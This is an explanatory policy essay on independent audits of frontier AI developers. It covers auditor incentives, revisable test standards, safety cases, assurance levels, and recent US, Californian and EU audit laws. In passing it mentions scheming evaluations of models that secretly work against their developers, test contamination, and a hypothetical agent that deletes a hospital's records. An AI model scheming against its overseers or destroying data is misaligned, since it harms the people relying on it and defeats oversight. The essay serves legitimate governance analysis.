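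If governments are willing to revoke licences, supporters can answer that this is a much heavier penalty than a fine. Scholl points to accounting, where governments have avoided destroying large firms because so few would remain. AI has even fewer qualified auditors. If three licensed bodies served the whole industry, closing one would leave a third of the companies without an auditor, and all three bodies would know that officials had this reason not to act. Temporary bans on new clients, or fines that take a share of revenue, would be more believable threats.

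Customers may not demand strict audits either. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code, but Scholl expects some buyers of AI to prefer the lightest certification, because they want new features and other people would bear much of the harm. Banks that bought AAA-rated bundles, by contrast, risked their own money.

Assigning auditors at random would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and reformers have suggested it for credit ratings. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to make the market work, since an auditor chosen by lottery has no reason to invent better tests. That is a fair objection to a simple lottery, but a much weaker one if the lottery is weighted by performance. Suppose one auditor finds nine of ten planted faults and another finds six. The first could get nine tickets and the second six, so that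 the better auditor wins 60% of the work. The two would still compete, but to impress whoever plants the faults rather than the companies.

Combining that lottery with a levy would keep most of what Freedman wants, including private firms, public standards and careers outside the laboratories. It would remove the feature Scholl objects to most, a company's ability to leave a strict auditor for a lenient one. The government would still need people who can plant convincing faults and judge the auditors' reports. Because the field has so few specialists, the government would have to hire many of them away from the auditors it is supposed to check.

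## Writing audit standards that can be revised

A lottery that gives more work to better auditors needs a common way to compare them. The third question in the 2020 proposal was how to balance such standardisation with flexibility as the technology changes. For now, each company writes its own standards under the White House accord. One signatory could promise to review its monitors' alerts within a day and another within a month, and both could pass their audits.

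### The case for a common standard and the case against

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), assessors lack technical standards for testing frontier models, so they design their studies in different ways and their results are hard to compare. For example, one auditor might report that a model refuses 98% of dangerous biology requests, and another might report 90% for a rival model. The first model isn't necessarily safer, because its auditor may have typed plain requests while the other hired experts to disguise theirs.

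A common standard would also save money. If six developers each negotiate with four auditors, they need 24 contracts, and OpenAI took about two months to agree on its four. With a standard contract, a developer and an auditor would mainly have to settle the scope and the dates.

A company would also find it harder to pick a lenient auditor. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues warn that loose standards invite "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for the auditor whose methods give the most favorable result.

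They are just as worried about rigid standards, which can turn an audit into box-ticking that misses the real risks. Standards bodies usually take years to update a document, while AI capabilities change within months. Fixed standards are also subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, people work to improve the measure and neglect what it was supposed to track. The problem is unusually direct in AI because a developer can train a model on the target, and if every auditor uses the same test, the developer has only one test to train for.

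### Parts that can stay fixed and parts that can't

A standard's stable parts provide most of its benefits, while most of the dangers come from its tests. A task force could therefore write a standard in four separate parts (rules for auditors' conduct, a format for reports, the claims that companies must support, and the tests) and revise each at its own pace.

Rules of conduct for evaluators can last longest because they need not depend on a particular model or test. On 4 December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published a standard and checklist called AEF-1, according to Transluce's *Governance*. SecureBio, which helped write it, says its main requirements are that evaluators have sufficient access, choose their own methods, control what they write, disclose conflicts of interest and never accept payment that depends on the results.

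AEF-1's checklist question about conflicts of interest still needs revision. It asks whether anyone on the evaluation simultaneously works for the company under test or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. One evaluator on METR's recent assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still answer "No". METR doesn't seem to have hidden the talks, since Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures. AEF-1 also has a broader rule that evaluators must clearly disclose relevant conflicts, which surely covers job talks. The forum could keep that rule and fix the question, perhaps by copying the scientific journal PNAS, which asks authors about the previous 48 months.

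A report format can be nearly as stable. *Audit Cards* (2025) drew on 28 earlier works to propose a template with six kinds of information: who the auditors are, what they examined, their methods, their access and resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. These headings would suit almost any audit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that an international meeting of evaluators did not settle how flexible such templates should be, since evaluations vary so widely. One simple answer is to fix the headings and let auditors write "not applicable" with a reason.

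The claims should change when the risks do. In 2020 few people would have asked a developer to show that its AI agents stay out of other companies' computers, but since the attack on Hugging Face this has been an obvious thing to audit. Reviewing the claims yearly, and adding to them after serious incidents, would probably be enough, but a yearly review would be far too slow for the tests.

### How quickly tests wear out

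The first version of METR's best-known measurement was soon outdated. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR published the first version in March 2025, when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR used that version only for models up to November 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build harder ones.

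By April 2026 a model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that its time horizon could therefore be estimated only as between 5 and 66 hours. If a company had promised tighter safeguards for any model that could do a week's work (40 hours), an auditor could not have determined from that estimate whether the promise applied.

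Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year (2<sup>12/3.6</sup> ≈ 10). Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

Making a test very hard at the outset would not avoid the problem, because timing people on even one of its longest tasks would take most of the test's useful life. For a set of tasks to last two years at this rate, its longest tasks would have to be about 100 times as long as today's time horizon (2<sup>24/3.6</sup> ≈ 102). Today's horizon is 27 hours, so those tasks would take a person roughly 2,750 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work.

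Replacing the tasks also changes the measurement. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considered the better set worth the change. It published both figures. Any auditor who replaces a test should do the same, so that readers can tell how much of a change comes from the models and how much from the test.

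In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that the tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement if the auditor requires 80% or 95% success instead of 50%. He's right for claims about reliability, such as a promise that an agent rarely makes mistakes in a customer's accounts. A higher threshold is much less useful for claims about danger, because an attacker may be able to try repeatedly. If the attempts are independent and each has a 50% chance of success, an attacker who tries five times succeeds at least once in 97% of cases (1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>).

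Even a fresh test may be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its original tasks and real work. In those tasks, for example, software can score every answer, no other agents take part, and few tasks penalise mistakes. The gap between test results and real work may be large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In METR's tests, models had about the same success rate on tasks of up to 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the two organisations measured different work, and OpenAI's own rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for one kind of coding. But an auditor who relied on METR's figure alone could badly overestimate what the agents do inside OpenAI.

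The problem gets worse with more complicated systems. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that testing many agents instead of one model adds many more sources of variation.

Some methods are weak from the start. In July 2025, UK AISI found that many tests for "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers, relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. If a standard had already made those tests compulsory, auditors would have had to keep using them after the criticism. Practices can also become outdated, such as testing only a model's final version, which Apollo Research says was common until recently.

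### Fixing the claim and leaving the evidence open

Better access doesn't solve this by itself, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues. An evaluator could spend six months in a company's offices and read every log, but this would do little to test the company's claims if nobody had decided which findings would count against them.

Claims-based assurance starts with that decision. The 2020 proposal pointed to one version, the Claims-Arguments-Evidence framework, which links each claim to its evidence through an explicit argument. Goal Structuring Notation, which engineers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, shows the same kind of reasoning in a diagram. A "goal" is a claim, a "strategy" explains how smaller goals together support a larger one, and a "solution" is a piece of evidence. The diagram can also show the argument's context and assumptions.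 Engineers call the finished argument a safety case.

Here is an invented example. A developer has people check only a sample of what its AI agents do, and justifies this with the claim that its strongest model can't complete a 40-hour research project without human help. The argument divides the claim into three smaller ones:

1. The model succeeds at fewer than 10% of 40-hour tasks.
2. The testers got the best performance they could out of the model.
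3. The model they tested is the one the staff use.

In the first audit, the model solves one of 20 eight-hour tasks. The auditor reasons that a model that nearly always fails eight-hour tasks will rarely complete 40-hour ones, and accepts the first part of the claim. A year later, the developer's new model solves 19 of the 20. The old test can't distinguish a model that can complete ten-hour tasks from one that can complete 60-hour tasks, so the auditor replaces it with 30 tasks that take people about 40 hours each.

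| Part of the argument | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The model can't complete a 40-hour project unaided | Same |
| Limit | Success at fewer than 10% of 40-hour tasks | Same |
| Test | 20 eight-hour tasks | 30 tasks of about 40 hours |
| Result | 1 of 20 solved | 9 of 30 solved |
| Best performance | A second team tries other tools and instructions | Same requirement, new trials |
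| Same model | The model's digital fingerprint matches the one in use | Same check, new fingerprint |
| Conclusion | The evidence supports the claim | The claim is false |

The fixed claim matters most between the two audits. When the new model solves 19 tasks, the test is outdated and the developer no longer has any evidence for its claim. The developer will be tempted to carry on as before, but it should go back to checking everything its agents do until the new test is ready. The fixed limit also prevents the developer from deciding, after seeing the nine successes, that 30% was acceptable all along.

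The new test is expensive to build. If three people attempt each task to time it, the old set takes 480 hours of skilled work and the new one takes 3,600, about two years of one person's time. A standards body could split the cost among developers, and would need to start building the new test before the old one fails.

Claims-based assurance can become box-ticking too. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise. An auditor should therefore look for evidence against a claim as well as check the evidence for it. Good reasoning can also rest on a badly run test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outsiders who repeat a developer's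 tests often find errors in how the developer ran them.

### Four levels of assurance

A safety case sets out the reasons for believing a claim, but readers also need to know how hard the auditor looked for problems. The AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* are meant to show this. Brundage and colleagues designed them for whole companies, although the lowest level covers little beyond one system.

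| Level | Scope | Access | Duration | Deception it can withstand | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Almost none | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices | A partial view inside key systems, samples of training logs, incident records, interviews in several departments | Months at least | Selective reporting, but not sustained concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
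| AAL-3, high | In principle, everything the company does | All models, training data and safety-related internal messages | Several years | Most concealment, but not the most sophisticated kinds | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, with independent checks on the hardware | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several separate audit teams | Continuous | Determined deception by a company with ample resources, unless it uses an entirely new method | Perhaps late 2027 |

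At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing turned up no sign that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor largely takes the company's word for everything else, so the finding goes out of date quickly.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, checks that the model tested is the one in use, and finds out whether staff followed the release procedure. These checks can expose sloppiness and selective reporting of favourable results. But the auditor still assumes that the company isn't lying and that the areas sampled are typical of the rest.

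At AAL-3, auditors can examine any decision and watch training and releases as they happen. They could report, for example, that the company's records of computing use rule out a large undisclosed training run. Somebody other than the audited company must pay, so Accenture could not do an AAL-3 audit for Anthropic under their present arrangement. AAL-4 is for readers who have very little trust in the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

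The dates for the top two levels depended on large investments starting soon. AAL-2 looks feasible now, but the best-known recent projects fall short of it in some respects. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2 and include training data and monitoring records. But AAL-2 requires interviews with staff in safety, security, policy and product, and OpenAI decides whom Apollo may question.

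Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. Even if an AAL-2 audit cost $5 million, auditing all six of the accord's signatories would cost $30 million, half of what the smallest version of the pooled fund would collect each year.

A standard could require a level of confidence and let auditors decide how to reach it. The current definitions of the levels don't quite allow this, because they also list particular kinds of access and methods, some of which will go out of date. Brundage and colleagues describe the levels as preliminary sketches and call for policy research to specify them more rigorously. It would help to keep the list of methods in an appendix, so that the body that maintains the standard could change it without redefining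 the levels.

### What the existing documents fix

The Frontier Model Forum's report is the least binding of the existing documents. It describes what the Forum's members do or have considered, and says that no prescribed standards existed at the time. It divides outside assessments into three kinds, which confirm a developer's work, test the same claims by other methods, or add missing expertise. These categories are useful for planning an assessment, but no company could fail an audit against the report. The Forum revises its guidance by publishing more reports, and planned one that would relate its terms to existing standards.

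Companies can fail an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, a formal standard that two international standards bodies published in 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and procedures for correcting problems. A 2025 companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. The requirements stay relevant when models change because they concern management. That also means a certificate shows that a company has a process for managing risk, but not that any particular model is safe. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years. If METR's trend continued, time horizons would double more than 16 times in five years, so a standard on that schedule shouldn't contain any tests of what models can do.

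AEF-1 covers the relationship between an evaluator and a developer in much more detail, and leaves the choice of tests to the evaluator. It is about 19 pages long, and Bak-Coleman compares it with the one-page conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Despite its length, AEF-1 still has the gaps he found. When companies began to promise embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum responded with a separate letter nine months after AEF-1, adding conditions such as the use of several evaluation organisations across different areas of risk. The response was quick, but evaluators now have to read two documents together. The forum could merge them into a numbered second edition and list the changes.

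Governments have concentrated on how to run tests. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes the network's aim as building internationally recognised ways to evaluate advanced AI. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. In July, the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) announced the network's guidance on tests that software scores without direct human judgement. Another language model often does the scoring, so the guidance will need revision as the scoring models change.

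None of these documents is enough on its own. A task force could take its conduct rules from AEF-1, with a better checklist, and its report headings from *Audit Cards*. It would still have to write the claims and find someone to maintain the tests.

### Revising a standard without weakening it

Each audit test should have an expiry date, so that it lapses unless somebody renews it. This is safer than leaving it in force until a committee finds time to remove it. AI progress is too uneven to rely on dates alone, so a test should also expire when, for instance, any model solves 80% of it. If no replacement is ready, company claims that depend on the expired test should count as unsupported. Otherwise, companies would benefit from the delay.

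Audit findings need expiry conditions too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) recommends that each finding state its assumptions and lapse when one of them stops being true. Deciding which changes should cancel a finding is difficult, and the paper acknowledges that there is no consensus yet. If every small update cancels a finding, nobody can rely on it for more than a few days, but if only major updates do, a company can keep the finding valid while making a large change in small steps. One option is to run a short automated test after every update and repeat the full audit when the results change by more than an agreed amount.

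Scheduled reviews give companies, auditors and the public a known time to object, but they are slow. The task force's successor could review tests every three months, claims and report formats every year, and rules of conduct every two or three years. Specialists are scarce and quarterly reviews would take up a lot of their time, so a small paid staff should do most of the work between meetings.

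**Emergency amendments.** After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, a panel of perhaps five people could add a test or suspend a compromised one within days. A company might call its own missed deadline an emergency and ask for relief, so the panel should have no power to relax a limit. Each amendment should lapse after 90 days unless the full committee confirms it. A frightened panel might still add a bad test, which auditors would have to use for up to three months.

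**Secret and rotating tests.** SecureBio keeps some of its biology tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on tasks that others have seen. If a model solves 85 of 100 shared tasks but only 60 of 100 equally hard private ones, it has probably learned from the shared ones. SecureBio also puts unusual sequences of characters, called "canary strings", in its files to help detect whether tasks have leaked. It gives developers only summary scores, so they can't tell which tasks to train for.

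Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice a bad test. Canada's AI Safety Institute has argued that evaluators should be open about an evaluation's purpose and methods but withhold dangerous details and material that could contaminate future tests, according to UK AISI. A second auditor could check the hidden questions. Rotating the tasks only slows their exposure. If each audit draws 200 tasks at random from a pool of 1,000, a developer that breaks its promise and keeps every prompt will have seen about two-thirds of the pool after five audits (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.67). The auditor must keep adding tasks or use a secure enclave that hides the prompts from the developer.

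An auditor who finds that a required test no longer works shouldn't have to wait for the standard's next review to use a different one. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports a standard process in which auditors choose their own methods and can change the scope as problems emerge. A standard could let auditors depart from any listed test as long as they explain the departure in the report and still address the same claim. They should register the new method before running it, so that they don't choose an easier test after seeing a bad result.

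Lenient auditors will also use this freedom to depart from the standard, and their explanations may turn into stock phrases. The body that maintains the standard could publish every departure with the auditor's name. It should recheck the work of any auditor whose departures repeatedly favour its clients. If eight out of ten auditors abandon the same test, the test is probably flawed, and the body's staff can start replacing it before the next review.

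## Licensing auditors and accepting audits across labs and countries

Publishing the names of auditors who depart from a standard helps people who follow auditing closely, but it does little for a hospital in Lyon that wants to use an AI model audited by a Californian firm. The hospital has never heard of the firm and can't assess its tests, so it has to rely on someone else's judgement of the firm.

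### The chain behind an audit report

A stranger can reasonably rely on an audit when four things are in place:

1. A standard sets out what the auditor must establish.
2. Somebody with no stake in the result has judged the auditor competent.
3. A separate body checks the auditor's work and can punish bad work.
4. An authority, such as a regulator or a court, accepts the result.

Governments handle the second step in several ways. Registration puts an auditor on a public list and may involve no judgement of skill. Accreditation means an outside body has formally found the auditor competent. A licence officially permits the auditor to do the work, and the government can withdraw the licence.

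In the United States, auditors of listed companies largely regulated themselves until Enron collapsed in December 2001. The next year Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Firms that audit listed companies must register with the board. The board writes the auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, and can fine or ban firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, appoints the board's members and accepts the audited accounts. Listed companies and brokers pay for the board through a compulsory fee, so no company can cut the board's funding in response to a harsh inspection.

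The inspections matter more than the register, because without them few outsiders would know about auditors' serious mistakes. The board reported that in about 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, down from 46% the year before. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But auditors still make serious mistakes after a century of practice and two decades of inspections.

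### California's register of auditors

California's two laws of 9 September 2026 supply parts of this chain for AI. Under AB 1405, anyone who wants to sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state from 1 January 2029 must first register with the Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

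That definition is narrower than it sounds. California already requires large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an audit of whether a developer does so would probably count. A test of how well a model writes computer viruses might not count unless it were part of such an audit.

An auditor registers by giving its contact details, its certifications, the laws it audits against, a description of up to 500 words and a written procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor uses and give the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes all this with a notice that registration is not an endorsement, and it doesn't have to test the auditor's skill first.

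The rules on independence are stricter:

- An auditor may not take a job if it has a financial, business or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such a tie.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a monitoring system that it designed for the company.
- Nobody on the audit may seek or discuss a job with the company while the audit lasts.
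- The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

If an engineer left a developer's monitoring team in March to join an auditor, the auditor could not send her to audit the monitors until the following March, but it could send her to audit something she had no part in. If the law had applied to METR's assessment, the rule on job talks would have barred the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. An auditor may still accept a job with the developer the day after the audit ends, because legislators removed a 12-month waiting period that was in an earlier draft.

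The auditor's report must cover the audit's scope, the results and the evidence for them, possible remedies, and whether the company followed its own safety protocols. It must also list what the auditor could not assess and any material gaps in access. This requirement would give every auditor a right similar to the one Apollo had to negotiate with OpenAI. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company, and nobody has to publish it.

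Licensed accountants and their firms count as meeting the rules on independence and reports if they follow their own profession's standards. This could bring large, experienced firms into AI auditing quickly. Those standards cover conflicts of interest in detail but contain very little about language models. However, the law separately requires auditors to use suitable industry standards where these exist.

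AB 1405 is weakest at the third step of the chain because it sets up no routine inspections. The agency may investigate when somebody reports a violation, and it can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. New York City also relied on complaints to enforce its hiring law, and it found far fewer problems than New York State's auditors did. AB 1405 does protect an auditor's employees who report it, and it requires auditors to keep their evidence for ten years, so a later legislature could add inspections that build on these rules.

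The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued by the governor in September, requires the agency to open the auditor register by 1 December 2027. The law gives the agency until 1 January 2029. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the new deadline, but the May date applies to the criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs). The order leaves the start of the ban on unregistered auditors at January 2029, so registration will be open but optional for 13 months.

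### The voluntary tier

SB 813, the other law, creates the IVOs. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO is an auditor the agency has designated because it has shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the tests they plan to use. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example over misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. Each IVO will report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and changes in its funding.

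Hiring an IVO is voluntary, and the main incentive is legal. If somebody sues a company over harm from an AI system, the company's audit under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Suppose a customer's AI agent deletes a hospital's records, and an audit six months earlier had approved the developer's safeguards. The developer could use the audit as evidence that it had been careful. The hospital could reply that the audit never covered agents, or that the developer ignored the auditor's recommendations. Courts will have to decide how much weight an audit carries, so companies can't yet tell how much one is worth to them.

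SB 813 also tells the agency to avoid duplicate work where practicable, by accepting reports and audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements" if they satisfy its own. A Mondaq article concludes that a company could reuse an earlier audit, such as one under ISO/IEC 42001, after a gap analysis, which identifies the new requirements that the earlier audit didn't cover so that only those need further work. The law doesn't use the term "gap analysis". The clause applies to a section that is mostly about how auditors qualify as IVOs, so it may save more work for auditors than for developers. The agency could settle this when it publishes its criteria.

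Neither law sets a standard. The earlier version of SB 813 that the California State Assembly analysed would have created a permanent commission to write both minimum and more demanding standards. The final law asks the agency to identify existing standards and convene working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature. These working groups are closer in membership and purpose to the 2020 task force than anything else now in American law.

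### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (H.R. 9925), would go further than California by making outside audits compulsory. It sorts developers by size, using revenue and spending figures that cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | What outsiders must check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Nothing |
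| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Every year, whether the company follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion | Also, continuously, whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

A company must pass both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier. Because of the revenue test, a laboratory that spent $20 billion on a model and sold nothing would escape audits altogether.

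The yearly audit checks whether a company complies with its own framework. If the framework promises a review of every alert within a week, the auditor checks only whether that happens, even if a week is far too long. The auditor must have experience with frontier safety but doesn't need a licence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

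Very large developers would also have to hire an IVO with a federal licence. The IVO would judge whether a week is too long, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which the bill defines much as California law does. This is a judgement about society as much as a technical one, so two competent IVOs could agree on every test result and still reach different conclusions.

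Several of the bill's rules address problems that auditors have had with voluntary contracts. The IVO must send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It must file a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier approval no longer holds. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Federal and state law officers can ask for a review of any redaction they consider excessive.

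A new official in the Commerce Department would license the IVOs, and would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be too risky. The IVO would keep its licence, however, if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had failed to act. This gives auditors a strong reason to write problems down. The bill also protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries that result from wilful misconduct. Without this protection, small evaluators could hardly enter the market, because one lawsuit would ruin them. But in the earlier model of the auditor's choice, the protection removes much of the penalty for leniency, so the main deterrent is the threat of losing the licence. The developer also still picks its IVO, so the comparison with rating agencies applies here.

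Fathom, which proposed licensed verifiers in 2025, supports the bill because it doesn't fix a single testing method in law. Competing IVOs could improve their methods, and the government would revoke the licences of those whose work failed. The bill also makes obsolete methods a ground for revocation.

### Where the bill stands

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill. It went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

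OpenAI supports its requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the rest. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, had backed the requirement, the first federal mandate of that kind the company has supported.

Most of the dispute is over state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The bill would end Illinois's compulsory audits. California's register might survive because AB 1405 puts its duties on auditors and the bill protects only developers, though a court could disagree.

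Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the ban on state laws in an earlier draft a "generational mistake", Roll Call (2026) reported. Trahan has since changed course, releasing an outline on 19 November that would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the new text by the end of the month. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, is drafting a separate bill on testing and auditing with its own federal minimum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so a version that keeps stronger state laws looks more likely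 than the original.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to review models itself instead of relying on private verifiers. Government reviewers would have important advantages, since they wouldn't depend on developers for future contracts, could compare a model with classified intelligence about weapons, and could act on their findings without referring them to anyone. But the government would have to compete with AI companies for the same few hundred specialists while paying civil-service salaries, and a president who disliked a finding could pressure the agency that made it. The FRONTIER Act would combine the two approaches by letting officials order an extra assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings. An agency with 30 good specialists could probably recheck private audits well, but it would need many times that number to do every audit itself.

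### Europe's rules on external evaluators

The European Union relies on a code of practice that describes how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Developers can choose whether to sign it, but they must comply with the Act either way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

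The safety chapter applies to the most capable models. The Act presumes that these include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, as well as testing it themselves. An evaluator qualifies if it knows the relevant risk, has experience of testing models, keeps information secure and agrees to protect trade secrets. The developer must give the evaluator enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluator's test runs without permission.

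A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when it looked early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. While evaluators are this scarce, the second exception could exempt many of the models the rule is meant to cover.

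The Act let the Commission start enforcing these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Practice in 2026 suggests that enforcement will be needed. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, but OpenAI, a signatory, gave SecureBio four for the Astra model. That doesn't prove a breach, because the 20-day figure is only an example and other teams tested the model too.

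Europe has both ends of the four-step chain, a fairly detailed standard and an authority with real powers, but little in between. The code creates no register, licence or inspectorate for evaluators. The developer decides who qualifies and explains its choice to the Commission's AI Office. California has rules for auditors but hardly any standard.

### How other industries recognise foreign tests

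A German importer can rely on a Japanese laboratory's test of an electric motor without knowing the laboratory, because Japan's national accreditation body has checked the laboratory's equipment, staff and methods against an international standard. Accreditation bodies from other countries have examined the Japanese body, and they re-examine it every few years. Bodies that pass sign an agreement to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. The international agreement for laboratories took effect in 2001 and now covers more than 100 economies.

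These agreements establish that a test was competent, but they don't oblige a regulator to accept it. That usually requires a treaty between governments. The United States and the European Union agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the agreement began to work only in 2017, and the United States didn't finish approving the inspectorates of all the EU's member states until 2019. AI auditing probably won't move faster, since drug inspection was already a mature field with similar rules on both sides.

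Recognition also depends on the regulator being able to check the foreign auditor. For more than a decade, China did not let the American accounting board properly inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong whose clients sold shares in New York. Congress threatened in 2020 to remove those clients from American exchanges, and the board got full access in 2022. A European regulator would have a similar problem if it accepted Californian audits but could not see the auditors' working papers.

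In AI, ISO/IEC 42001 certificates fit the accreditation system best, because accredited bodies can issue them. For high-risk products, the AI Act lets foreign bodies do the required assessments if their country has an agreement with the EU. Evaluators of general-purpose models don't need such an agreement, because the EU's code of practice doesn't require evaluators to be European. It is therefore easier for an evaluator to work in other countries than to have its reports accepted there.

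### A Californian audit in Brussels

Suppose an IVO spends 100 working days auditing a developer in San Francisco. It tests whether the developer's model helps novices make biological weapons, tries to bypass the model's safeguards, and checks whether staff followed the safety framework. The developer then attaches the report to the file it sends to the AI Office, as the code requires for external evaluations. The table shows, with invented figures, how much of the audit an evaluator would have to repeat.

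| Part of the audit | Days in California | What happens in Europe | Extra days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tests of the model's knowledge of biology | 40 | They transfer, if Europeans get the same version | 0 |
| Attempts to get round the safeguards, in English | 20 | The evaluator repeats a sample in other European languages | 8 |
| Check that staff followed the safety framework | 25 | The facts transfer, but somebody must compare the framework with the code | 7 |
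| Proof of competence and independence | 5 | The evidence transfers, but the Californian designation has no legal force | 2 |
| Writing the report and agreeing redactions | 10 | The AI Office needs passages that the public version leaves out | 5 |
| Tests for harmful manipulation of people | 0 | New work, because the code covers this risk and California's definition of catastrophe does not | 15 |
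| Total | 100 | | 37 |

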